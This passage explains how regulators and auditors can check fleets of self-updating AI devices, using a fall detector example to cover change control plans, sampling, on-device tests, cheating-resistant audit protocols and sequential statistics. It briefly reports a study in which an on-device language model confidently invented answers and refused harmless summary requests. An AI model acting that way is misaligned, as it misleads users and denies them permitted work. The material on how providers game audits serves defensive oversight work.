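
The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. If it authorises both, the maker can carry out the listed changes without another application.

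*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), describes the same three parts under slightly different names. The FDA belongs to IMDRF, but the document does not bind any country, and some regulators may not accept such plans at all. The document limits planned changes to those that keep the product within its original purpose. A maker could use a plan to retrain a model on newer data so that it works for more of the patients it was meant for, but not to turn a fall detector into a heart attack detector.

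IMDRF expects the maker to set a numerical pass mark for each change in advance, one that is statistically sound and clinically meaningful. The plan also needs a mechanism to stop any change that fails to meet it. The maker has to check that the changed software still meets its other requirements, including those the change was not supposed to affect. This check is broader than Ajarra and Basu's rule, which protects a single property. A change to the plan itself will usually need a new authorisation.

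A plan can also cover changes that differ from one device to another. IMDRF and the FDA's guidance both distinguish uniform changes, which reach every device in the same form, from local changes, which depend on a particular hospital or patient. The maker states which kind it plans, how often updates will occur and whether software or a person will implement them. The plan may describe how the maker will deploy, monitor, verify and document local changes separately.

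IMDRF lets the maker decide how to do this, which is the most difficult part with a large fleet. If testing one adapter took a minute, a single computer would need 69 days to test the 100,000 adapters that the fall detectors produce in one night. The maker could use more computers, but it would still have to collect adapters trained on people's private movements. Having each device test its own adapter would be more practical, but the regulator would then have to trust a test it could not watch.

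### The EU rules on systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems in general. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the maker) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its intended purpose.

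The fourth paragraph of *Article 43*, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user keeps the system. For systems that continue to learn, the same paragraph exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. That documentation must describe in detail the changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant, so a statement that "the detector will adapt to its wearer" would probably not be enough.

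The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so call for a new assessment. In a fleet with 20 configurations, an update to a phone's operating system could put an app's provider in breach of its own assessment, even if the provider changed nothing.

The FDA's rules and the EU AI Act both require a new review only for important changes that were not planned in advance. The FDA reviews the plan for changes before the product goes on sale, whereas under the AI Act the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself for many high-risk uses. Article 43(4) of the Act also refers to "the system" as if all copies were alike. If one detector out of 100,000 learned something outside the planned range, it is unclear whether that copy or the whole product would need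 a new assessment.

Providers do not have to follow these rules yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The 2027 date applies to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for instance in hiring. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts, and would probably apply to a fall detector sold as a medical device. Until the duties apply, there will be no enforcement decisions to show how much detail a provider's plan needs.

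### Fixed dates, events and continuous checks

Advance approval settles which changes need an audit, but someone still has to notice when a change goes beyond the approved range. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the parts of a system that change faster more often. The proposal concerns the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the paper does not test it on a fleet of devices.

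They suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture. New releases and serious incidents would each trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, including settings and the behaviour of the service that customers use. The fall detector has parts that change at each of these speeds:

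| Part of the fall detector | When it changes | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's procedures for testing and complaints | Over months or years | A review every year |
| Base model, runtime and training procedure | With each release | An audit before the release |
| Operating system on the device | When its supplier updates it | A test on each affected configuration |
| Adapter | Every night | An automatic test on the device |

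Reviews on fixed dates take place even if nobody has reported a problem. Reviews triggered by an event save work when nothing important has changed, but they depend on someone detecting the event and being willing to report it. Gradual change may not produce such an event. Suppose a plan allowed each night's new adapter to miss one more fall than the previous one. A detector that started with 12 misses could reach 21 in nine nights and fail the audit, even though every update followed the plan. Each new adapter therefore has to be compared with the audited standard, not with the previous night's adapter.

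Brundage and colleagues also recommend that a certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would automatically lose some or all of its force until an auditor reviewed the change. They compare this to aviation, where an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. They acknowledge that experts have not yet agreed on how large a change in an AI system should require a new certificate. Financial auditors, by contrast, have established thresholds for which errors matter.

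### A change plan for the fall detector

A plan for the fall detector needs at least one permitted change, one limit and one trigger. The plan could permit each device to retrain its adapter every night, while charging, on the movements it recorded that day. The base model, training procedure and alarm threshold would stay as they were in the audit, and the device's purpose would still be to detect falls.

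The limit could be 20 missed falls out of the 200 recorded, which is also the audit's pass mark. If a new adapter misses more than that, the device keeps its current one. The device must also repeat the test after any software update, since the same adapter may behave differently on a new runtime. A real plan would also need a limit on false alarms.

One rejected adapter should not trigger an audit, because if one device in a thousand rejected its adapter on an ordinary night, the fleet would produce 100 triggers. The plan could instead require a new audit of a configuration when at least 2% of its devices have rejected their new adapters seven nights in a row. That is 40 devices in the smallest configuration, which has 2,000. If the 2% threshold applied to the whole fleet, it would be 2,000 devices, so every device in the smallest configuration might have to reject its adapters before an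 audit was triggered. Releasing a new base model would also trigger an audit, because it falls outside the permitted change.

This plan lets the adapters differ in everything except the test result. A detector could improve on the 12 falls that the audited version missed, whereas a rule that fixed every answer would forbid this. The numbers are invented, and a regulator might reasonably want a stricter limit for people who live alone.

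### Why a limit on weights is a poor substitute

Limiting how far the adapter's weights may move from their audited values would be simpler, because the device could calculate the distance quickly and without storing any recordings of falls. But the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the model behaves with them.

A much simplified detector can show this. Suppose it measures the force of an impact, x, and has an adapter with two weights, a and b. It multiplies the three numbers to get a score and raises the alarm if the score is at least 6. At the audit, a is 2 and b is 3, so the score is 6x and the alarm sounds for any impact of 1 or more. LoRA adapters similarly multiply two small tables of weights together.

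Suppose that training changes a to 20 and b to 0.3. The weights have moved by √(18² + 2.7²), or about 18.2, but the score is still 6x, so the detector behaves exactly as before. Suppose instead that a stays at 2 and b drops from 3 to 2.7. The weights have moved by only 0.3, but the score is now 5.4x, so the alarm goes off only for impacts of at least 1.11. If 30 of the 200 recorded falls had an impact between 1 and 1.1, the detector would miss those as well as the original 12, for a total of 42 falls, or 21%, and fail the audit.

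A rule that no adapter may move by more than 1 would block the harmless update and permit the harmful one. The maker could partly fix this by measuring the change in the product of a and b, which stays the same in the harmless case. But the maker still could not tell from this measurement whether a 10% drop in the product mattered, because that depends on how many falls lie just above the alarm threshold. If no falls had an impact between 1 and 1.11, the drop would not affect the test result.

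A limit on changes to the weights also misses every change made elsewhere. It would not have detected the changes in the experiments by Pape and colleagues, who altered only the program that ran each model. It would also miss a wearer raising the alarm threshold, because that leaves the adapter's weights unchanged.

A limit on weights could still help detect a corrupted file or a failed training run with little computation. A limit on behaviour covers only the situations in the recordings. If none of the 200 shows someone sliding out of a wheelchair, an adapter could stop recognising that kind of fall and still pass every night. The maker could reduce this gap by adding recordings or restricting how the adapter can change. Choosing the recordings more cleverly would help less if the adapter were flexible enough to treat each kind of fall separately, because the maker couldn't then use its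 result on one kind to predict its results on the others.

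## Choosing which devices to test, and how many

The change plan for the fall detector relies on each device to test its own adapter. An auditor who wants independent evidence has to test detectors that people are wearing, and can't realistically test all 100,000. A few hundred tests can show whether the fleet is likely to contain a serious number of failing devices, but measuring how many there are takes thousands.

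### The smallest sample that finds a failure

Suppose a share p of the fleet would fail the test. A device chosen at random passes with probability 1 − p. If the fleet is much larger than the sample, n devices all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be at most b, the accepted risk of missing the problem:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ b

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient sample:

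n = ln(b) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one failing device, b is 0.05. If 1% of the detectors fail, n is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 devices. If 0.1% fail, the auditor needs 2,995. The size of the fleet barely matters, so the auditor would also need 299 for a fleet of a million detectors with a 1% failure rate. The formula assumes that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Deciding when to stop based on results as they arrive requires other methods.

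Vets use the same reasoning to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, call p the design prevalence, a low infection rate that investigators choose beforehand and try to rule out. If all 299 detectors pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the fleet would fail. Several hundred people could still be wearing a failing detector, so the auditor has to judge how many failures are acceptable when choosing p.

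*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* explains that one positive result, here a failed detector, is not enough to conclude that the rate is above the chosen threshold. Even if only 0.1% of the detectors failed, a sample of 299 would include at least one failed detector about 26% of the time.

Estimating the share of detectors that fail requires testing many more of them. An auditor who expects 1% of the 100,000 detectors to fail has to test about 8,700 to be 95% sure that the estimate is within a fifth of the true share, according to the standard formula in Stevenson (2021), *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*.

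### When the test misses failing devices

The formula also assumes that every failing device fails when tested. If the test catches only a share s of them, called its sensitivity, then a randomly chosen device fails the test with probability p × s. This product replaces p:

n = ln(b) / ln(1 − p × s)

*Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a plan to have 95% confidence of detecting a cattle disease present in 3.5% of herds, using a blood test assumed to be 80% sensitive. Multiplying 3.5% by 80% gives 2.8%, and the formula then gives the 106 herds in the plan. With the same sensitivity, an auditor looking for a 1% failure rate among detectors would need 373 devices, instead of the 299 needed with a test that catches every failure.

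Shortening a fall detector's test to save battery could make the test less sensitive. Suppose a detector misses 24 of the 200 recorded falls and so fails the full test. If the test used only 50 of the recordings, chosen at random, and failed any detector that missed more than 10% of them, this detector would fail only about 59% of the time. If 1% of the detectors in a fleet were like this one, the auditor would need to test just over 500 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fail.

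The short test would also fail about 5% of detectors as good as the audited version, which missed 12 of the 200 falls. The auditor would therefore have to give the full test to every device that failed the short one. Meletis and colleagues note that disease surveys usually assume no false positives because investigators follow up each positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it.

### Sampling each configuration separately

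If failures are concentrated in one configuration, the auditor can find them with far fewer tests. Suppose all 1,000 failing detectors belong to the smallest configuration, which has 2,000 devices. Half of those devices fail, so the chance that five chosen at random all pass is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five tests there give a 97% chance of finding a failure, slightly better than 299 tests across the fleet. The auditor doesn't know which configuration has the failures, but can test five devices from each of the 20, or 100 in all. This is called stratified sampling, which means dividing the fleet into groups and drawing a random sample from each.

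Some faults do depend on a device's hardware and software. When Li and colleagues ran language models on four phones, 41 runs failed for reasons that did not appear in the phones' specifications. Twenty of them crashed when one program used its 16-bit format on the graphics processor, and another ten ran out of working memory even though the model's weights should have fit.

What a device learns may depend much more on its user. *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, reports that two phones with different AI chips trained bit-for-bit identical adapters in all four cases run on both. Those cases involved only two users, but they show that phones with different hardware can learn exactly the same thing. If detectors fail because of how people walk, the failures may be spread over every configuration. Five tests from each configuration would then have only a 63% chance of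 finding a failure.

The table shows the chance of finding at least one failing device under several designs. In each case, 1,000 of the 100,000 detectors fail. The last column assumes that all the failing detectors belong to one configuration of 20,000 devices, so 5% of the devices in that configuration fail.

| Sample | All failures in the smallest configuration | Failures spread evenly | All failures in a configuration of 20,000 |
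|---|---|---|---|
| 100 devices, 5 from each configuration | 97% | 63% | 23% |
| 300 devices, 15 from each configuration | over 99% | 95% | 54% |
| 299 devices at random from the fleet | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 300 devices, in proportion to each configuration's size | 98% | 95% | 95% |

Testing equal numbers from each configuration gives owners of rare devices more protection and owners of common devices less. The proportional sample does well in all three cases because it gives the smallest configuration six tests and the largest 60. An auditor can therefore safely cut the number of tests from 299 to 100 only with good reason to expect failures in small configurations.

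### Testing the riskiest devices more often

An auditor who can guess which devices are likely to fail can test more of those. Suppose a fifth of the wearers move very little, and their detectors fail six times as often as the others. If the failure rate for the whole fleet is 1%, the rate in this group is 3%, and 99 tests within it give a 95% chance of finding a failure. If the guess is wrong and the group's detectors fail at the same 1% rate as the rest, the chance drops to 63%.

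*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies this idea to companies that fine-tune language models for customers. The auditor repeats selected training steps to check the company's records. A score ranks the steps by how much the model's error and weights changed, and the auditor repeats some steps from the top of the ranking and others chosen at random. The benefit depends on how many of the bad steps rank near the top, which the researchers measure.

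The size of a weight change is a poor basis for passing or failing a detector, but it could help an auditor decide which detectors to test. A mistake in ranking the detectors by risk would then waste some tests without failing a good detector. An auditor with 200 tests could use 100 on the high-risk group and 100 on a random sample of the whole fleet. This would find at least one failure with a probability of 98% if the guess about risk were right, and 87% if the group were no different from the rest. The random sample matters more if the maker supplies the data for the ranking, because a dishonest maker could make its worst detectors look ordinary.

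### Weights that recover the figure for the fleet

Unequal sampling distorts a simple count of failures. Suppose the auditor tests five devices from each configuration and finds three failures, all in the smallest one. Three in 100 suggests a failure rate of 3%, but the smallest configuration supplied 5% of the sample and makes up only 2% of the fleet. The usual correction divides each result by the device's chance of selection:

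estimated failing share = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

N is the number of devices in the fleet, and the sum runs over the devices tested. The value yᵢ is 1 if device i fails and 0 if it passes, and πᵢ is the probability that the auditor would choose device i. In the smallest configuration that probability is 5 in 2,000, so each failure there counts as 400 devices. Three such failures count as 1,200 devices, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1.2% for the fleet.

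Weighting removes the distortion, but an estimate from a small sample is still uncertain. In a configuration of 20,000 devices, a single failure would count as 4,000 failures and add four percentage points to the estimate.

Weights also can't make similar devices more informative. If the auditor tested ten detectors in each of 30 care homes, detectors in the same home might fail together, since the residents might have similar routines. Stevenson corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of devices tested in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than devices from different groups) to 1 (identical). With a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 300 tests give about as much information as 300 / 2.8, or 107, independent ones.

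### The same devices again, or new ones

An auditor who tests every quarter can return to the same devices or draw new ones. Retesting the same ones shows how each detector changes. If 290 of 299 detectors passed in both January and April, and the other nine passed in January but failed in April, the auditor would know that devices were getting worse. With two separate samples, a similar rise in failures could partly reflect which devices the auditor happened to draw.

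Drawing a new sample each quarter covers more of the fleet. If 0.25% of the detectors fail throughout the year, four separate samples of 299 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, while testing the same 299 four times would have a 53% chance. A fixed group is also easier for the maker to identify and look after, and the people in it may wear their detectors more carefully because they know about the audit. The auditor could keep half of the sample each quarter and replace the rest, which would provide some evidence of how the same detectors change over time and some from more of the fleet.

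### Offline devices and volunteers

Because some devices never respond, drawing devices at random from the maker's list does not produce a random sample of results. Federated learning has the same problem. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a system that accepted only phones with recent versions of Android and at least 2 gigabytes of memory, and trained on them only while they were charging and connected to an unmetered network. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that timing can also exclude devices. When few phones are online, there may not be enough to start a round of training, and when many are online, each has only a small chance of selection.

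In simulations based on smartphone data, *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) found that the most active 30% of devices did 81% of the computation, compared with 54% when the simulation ignored differences between devices. The increase depended mainly on whether phones were in a suitable state to take part, such as connected and idle, rather than how fast they were.

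The devices that don't respond to an audit may also be the ones that fail. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 detectors fail, and 900 of those are among the 20,000 that are rarely online. Only 100 of the other 80,000 fail, or 0.125%. The auditor tests 299 devices that respond and believes the chance of finding a failure is 95%, but it is 31%. Replacing each device that doesn't respond with one that does makes the sample larger but doesn't correct the bias.

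*On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022) simulated a similar bias. The researchers used small samples of devices to choose a model's training settings, and favoured devices on which the current model already did well. On one set of images, this led to models that were wrong 90% of the time.

Weights can correct part of the problem. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) multiplies the chance that a device ever enrols by the chance that an enrolled device takes part in a given round. If half of the owners of an old model consent to testing, and 40% of their devices are online when the auditor contacts them, the combined chance is 20%. Each result from that group then has to count five times, on top of any weight from the sampling design.

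Morishita's method was developed for training, but its conditions also apply to an audit. Every kind of device must have some chance of inclusion, and among devices with the same recorded characteristics, those that take part must be typical of those that don't. If the auditor knows nothing about the individual owners who refuse, they can weight the sample to match known totals, such as the number of devices sold in each region, but this corrects only for differences that the totals capture. Morishita proves that errors in the weights can leave a bias that more rounds of training do not remove. The experiments used only simulated data.

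Weighting the results cannot make up for detectors that never go online. The auditor could wait longer for them to connect, visit some of their owners or ask owners to post their devices. Otherwise, the audit's conclusions apply only to the devices it could reach. Using volunteers adds a bias that is harder to predict, because both careful owners and people who have already had problems with their detectors might be keen to help.

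### Running the test on a device

Once the auditor has chosen a detector and its wearer has agreed, the test can run overnight while the device charges:

1. The device downloads the recordings and makes a temporary copy of its current model, including the adapter and alarm threshold.
2. It switches off learning and emergency calls for the copy, while the original goes on protecting the wearer.
3. It plays each recording to the copy through the usual runtime, at the usual numerical precision, and notes whether the alarm would have sounded.
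4. It reports the result with the versions of its software, then deletes the copy and the recordings.

Testing a copy keeps the test from changing the original detector. If the original learned from the recordings, the auditor would leave behind a detector trained on other people's falls, and it might do better on the next test because it had already learned from the same recordings.

The recordings should include ordinary movements as well as falls. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) used a similar mix to audit the language model that Apple offers app developers on its devices. The study kept the questions fixed and scored every answer with the same automatic rules. The model confidently invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, and refused 18% of harmless summary requests. Either test alone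 would have made the model look simply too bold or simply too cautious.

The auditor could instead copy the adapter to a laboratory and test it there. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) suggests that changing the processor alone may have little effect on the results. Moving two kinds of text classifier between one server's graphics processor and another server's main processor changed no labels in 128 comparisons for each kind. But the laboratory would have to reproduce the device's software and precision, which mattered much more in earlier experiments. Copying would also give the auditor an adapter shaped by the wearer's private movements, whereas a test on the device can leave the adapter there.

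Replaying recorded falls on a fall detector takes little storage or computing time. If each recording lasts 20 seconds, with 50 readings a second on three axes and two bytes per value, all 200 falls take up 1.2 megabytes. If the test takes one minute per device, testing 300 devices would take five hours of computing in total, but they could all run it on the same night.

Language models are a heavier load. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that generating text on a phone can take minutes and heat the processor to 80°C. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) found that phones were on average three times less energy-efficient at generating text than servers that handle many requests together. According to *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026), the energy used for each token (a word or piece of a word) depends mainly on the model and little on how a question is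 phrased. An auditor could therefore estimate energy use from a few trials. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) describes how to measure energy use on an unmodified phone.

Auditors need to set time limits carefully because phones vary so much in speed. Li and colleagues found that the same model ran 42 times slower on one phone than on another. If an auditor stopped every test after ten minutes, a test that took one minute on the fast phone would be cut off on the slow one, where it would need 42 minutes, and the results would leave out owners of slow phones.

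Replay also bypasses the sensor, so testing the whole device would require mounting it on a machine that imitates falls. These tests need repeating because physical inputs are never quite the same. Cidon and colleagues took two photos of a water bottle one second apart with the same untouched phone. The classifier labelled one correctly and the other as a bubble.

### Keeping the choice unpredictable

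A maker that knows which devices the auditor will test can repair those and neglect the rest. It should therefore hand over the full list of devices before the auditor draws the sample. Every night, each device could also send a fingerprint of its current adapter file (a short code that changes if the file changes). The auditor could then check that nobody replaced the adapter between the draw and the test.

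The recordings need similar protection. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars cheated in emissions tests, as an example of engineering a product for the test. A company can also game a test it has not seen in advance. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public library. According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which made its platform look cleaner than it was.

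An auditor could draw 200 recordings from a secret pool of 2,000 for each round. But in about one draw out of four, a detector that misses 9% of the falls in the pool would, by chance, miss more than 10% of the falls drawn. Testing every device on the same draw would make comparisons within a round fair, but comparisons between rounds would be less exact than with fixed recordings.

### Hiding the questions from the provider

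Godinot and colleagues designed a way to ask questions without revealing them to the provider. Their auditor, like the one in the lending example, measures the gap between two groups' approval rates. A provider that knows the questions can cheat easily. With 400 questions split equally between the groups, it can hide one percentage point of the gap by changing two answers.

Under the protocol, the provider and the auditor first agree on a much larger set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them and commits to the resulting table, so it cannot later change an answer undetected. The auditor then picks a random subset and fetches those answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading a table entry without revealing which one.

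To fetch the third of four answers, for example, the auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which it can't read. The other three answers are multiplied by 0, so the sum is the third answer in encrypted form, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

A provider that wants to cheat now has to change answers throughout the table. For a chance of at least 1 − δ of passing, Godinot and colleagues calculate the number of changes as:

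m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

Here d is the true gap over all the candidate questions and ε is the largest gap allowed. N_min and n_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the candidate set and in the auditor's sample. The provider needs the square root as a safety margin because it can't tell which answers the auditor will read.

The proof gives the number of changes needed to reach a gap at which passing is very likely, but a provider that made fewer changes might also pass, so this number isn't a strict minimum. The safety margin can also be larger than the allowed gap. With 200 people from each group in the sample and a δ of 5%, the margin is 0.21. If the allowed gap is 0.05, the provider can't get 0.21 below it, so the most it can do is remove the gap entirely. For a true gap of 0.06 and 2,000 candidates in two equal groups, that takes 60 changes, or 3% of the answers,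 compared with 0.5% when the provider knows the questions.

More changes make cheating easier to detect. The auditor includes a few questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. If there are five such questions, and the provider has an 80% chance of not recognising each one, the probability of catching the provider in this example rises from 2% to 11%.

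Godinot and colleagues made similar calculations for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, with a provider that wanted to hide half of its gap. The probability of detection roughly doubled. With 50 known answers, it rose from 68% to 90% for race in data on repeat offending, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in data on hate speech, where the gap was tiny and one group supplied 8% of the candidates. In all seven cases, the number of changes is what a provider would make to remove its whole gap instead of half, which explains most of the improvement. A provider willing to risk a smaller correction would be harder to catch than in these calculations.

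Retrieving an answer takes little time or network traffic. Reading one answer from a 1-gigabyte table took about 0.12 seconds and less than a megabyte of traffic, and reading one from an 8-gigabyte table took 3.6 seconds. The provider also has to answer every candidate question, including those whose answers the auditor never reads.

The protocol was built for providers that run a model on their own servers, and Godinot and colleagues did not test it on devices. A fall detector with 2,000 candidate recordings would have to process all of them instead of the usual 200, so a one-minute test would take ten minutes. The protocol would hide which 200 results the auditor read, but not which detector was being tested. It also prevents the answers from being changed later without proving which model produced them, so a dishonest maker could fill the whole table with the factory model's results.

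## Drawing conclusions while the evidence is still arriving

An auditor who plans to test 299 fall detectors gets the results over days or weeks, as the devices come online. If three of the first ten fail, the auditor will want to warn wearers at once. If the results are still unclear after 299, it makes sense to test more. An auditor who uses an ordinary statistical test can't reliably do either, because the test's error rates hold only if the auditor fixes the sample size beforehand and looks at the results once.

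### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the auditor tries to disprove. Here the claim is that at most 1% of the detectors in the fleet would fail. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least as many failures as the auditor saw if the rate were exactly 1%. By convention, the auditor rejects the claim when the p-value is 5% or less. In a sample of 100 detectors, the auditor needs at least four failures to reject it. A fleet with a 1% failure rate would produce four or more only 1.8% of the time.

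Now suppose the auditor recalculates the p-value after every detector and stops as soon as it is low enough. The auditor would then stop after one failure among the first five detectors, two among the first 35, or three among the first 82. Each of these events has a probability below 5%, but every look adds another chance of a false alarm. Over 100 tests, the overall probability of a false alarm is about 11%, and it keeps rising as testing continues. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that someone who never stops checking p-values is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

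Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in the monitoring of language models. Companies often have a second model, the judge, score a product's answers, and they check the judge against human scores. Li reran a common significance test on the most recent scores each time a new one arrived. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

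### The e-process

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that an auditor may check at any time. It works like the balance of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. A large balance is then evidence that the hypothesis is false. Formally, an e-process E is never negative, and for every stopping rule τ it satisfies:

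expected value of E at time τ ≤ 1, if the null hypothesis is true

A stopping rule may use all the results so far but none from the future. "Stop at the third failure" qualifies, and so does "stop when the budget runs out". The definition leads to a bound known as Ville's inequality:

P(E ever reaches 1/a) ≤ a, if the null hypothesis is true

For a = 0.05 the threshold is 20. To see why the bound holds, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 20 euros. If the chance of this were more than 5%, the average balance at stopping would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 euro, which the definition rules out. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every test and reject the hypothesis when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of ever rejecting a true hypothesis.

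### Testing a failure rate of 1% against 3%

The simplest e-process is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two failure rates predict each result. Suppose the auditor wants to disprove a rate of at most 1% and suspects a rate of 3%. A failure is three times as likely under the higher rate, so each failure multiplies the balance by 3. Each pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98:

E = 3^(failures) × (0.97/0.99)^(passes)

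After 100 tests, five failures give a balance of about 35, so the auditor rejects the 1% claim. Four failures give about 11, which is too low to reject it, although four would be enough in an ordinary test with a fixed sample of 100. In return, the auditor can stop as soon as three failures occur within the first 17 tests or four within the first 72.

The threshold of 20 is higher than a short audit needs. In a fleet with a 1% failure rate, the chance of a false alarm within 100 tests is only about 0.8%, because the 5% limit covers an unlimited number of tests. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an auditor who commits to a maximum number of tests can use a lower threshold and still stop early, though testing beyond that maximum may break the guarantee.

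The number of tests needed depends on the fleet's true rate. At 3%, the balance takes between 230 and 310 tests on average to reach 20. At 5% it takes between 85 and 115, and at 2% between 1,500 and 2,100. If the rate is between 1% and about 1.8%, the fleet breaks the 1% limit but the balance tends to shrink, because the results fit a rate of 1% better than a rate of 3%. The auditor can guard against this by dividing the initial euro between several bets, such as on rates of 1.5%, 3% and 10%. The sum of the balances is still an e-process.

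To show that the fleet is sound, the auditor has to reverse the bet and try to disprove a failure rate of 3% or more, because a balance that stays below 20 in the original bet doesn't show this. In the reversed bet, each pass multiplies the balance by 0.99/0.97 and each failure divides it by 3. The balance reaches 20 after 147 tests with no failures, or after 202 tests with one failure. An auditor who fixed the sample size in advance would need 99 tests without a failure to reach the same conclusion.

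### When the fleet changes during the test

A fleet that learns will not keep the same failure rate from one week to the next. If the rate at some test is p, the average factor by which that test multiplies the balance is:

3p + (0.97/0.99)(1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 1% and is smaller when p is lower. A test therefore has no expected profit if the failure rate at that moment is 1% or less, whatever it was before. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states the general condition, which is that the expected value of each factor, given everything observed so far, must be at most 1. The failure rate could be 0.2% in March and 0.9% in June, and the chance of a false alarm would still be at most 5%. This does require the auditor to draw each detector at random from the whole fleet.

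Change does affect what a rejection means. If the balance reaches 20 in June, the auditor can conclude that the rate was above 1% at some point during the audit, but not that it is above 1% in June. This limitation is more serious for the reversed bet. A run of 147 passes in spring lets the auditor reject the claim that the rate was at least 3% throughout, but this shows only that the rate was below 3% at some point. If the detectors got worse in May, the certificate would be out of date even though the calculation was correct.

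A long record of good results also delays detection of a later problem. After 500 tests with five failures, exactly the permitted 1%, the balance has fallen to about 0.01. If the failure rate then jumps to 3%, the balance has to grow 2,000-fold to reach 20, which takes at least 580 more tests on average. An audit started at the time of the jump would need at least 230. After 5,000 tests at a 1% failure rate, the auditor would need at least 3,700 more to detect the same jump.

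### Restarting the count

Change-point methods keep old successes from counting against new failures. Two of them predate e-processes. E. S. Page published CUSUM in 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure followed in the 1960s. If L is the factor for the latest result (3 or 0.97/0.99), the two methods update a score M as follows:

CUSUM: new M = L × max(old M, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: new M = L × (old M + 1)

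CUSUM treats any score below 1 as if it were 1, so 500 good tests don't delay the detection of a later problem. Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new 1-euro bet before every test, and the score is the total value of all the bets. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) notes that much of the classical theory required known distributions before and after the change. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) extended both methods to cases where neither distribution is known exactly and the results may depend on one another. One of their examples is the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, whose point margins varied too much for a standard model. The method detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

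This extra speed comes with a weaker guarantee. Each restart gives the score another chance to rise, so a false alarm will eventually occur even in a healthy fleet. Shin and colleagues instead guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the average number of tests before a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, that minimum is 1,000 tests, or 100 days for an auditor who tests ten detectors a day. With a threshold of 20, it would be only 20 tests. At the higher threshold, CUSUM would need roughly 500 tests to detect a jump from 1% to 3%, regardless of how long the good record before it was.

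An alarm also comes later than the change that caused it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) therefore proposes a monitor that separately estimates when the change happened. For a fleet, that date could show whether the trouble began with a particular software update. The monitor checks whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens, and it was much slower when only part of the data had changed.

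### Searching for the weakest group

Auditors often look for trouble where they expect it, but they can't then treat the results as a random sample of the fleet.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by testing two opposed hypotheses. The "model's null" is that every group above a minimum size, such as 5% of cases, reaches the required score. Rejecting it means that the system has a failing group. If the model's null is true, no choice of group gives the auditor an expected profit, so the auditor may choose each case based on earlier results. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will find a failing group within a set number of tests and stay with it. If this null is rejected, the system has passed this particular audit.

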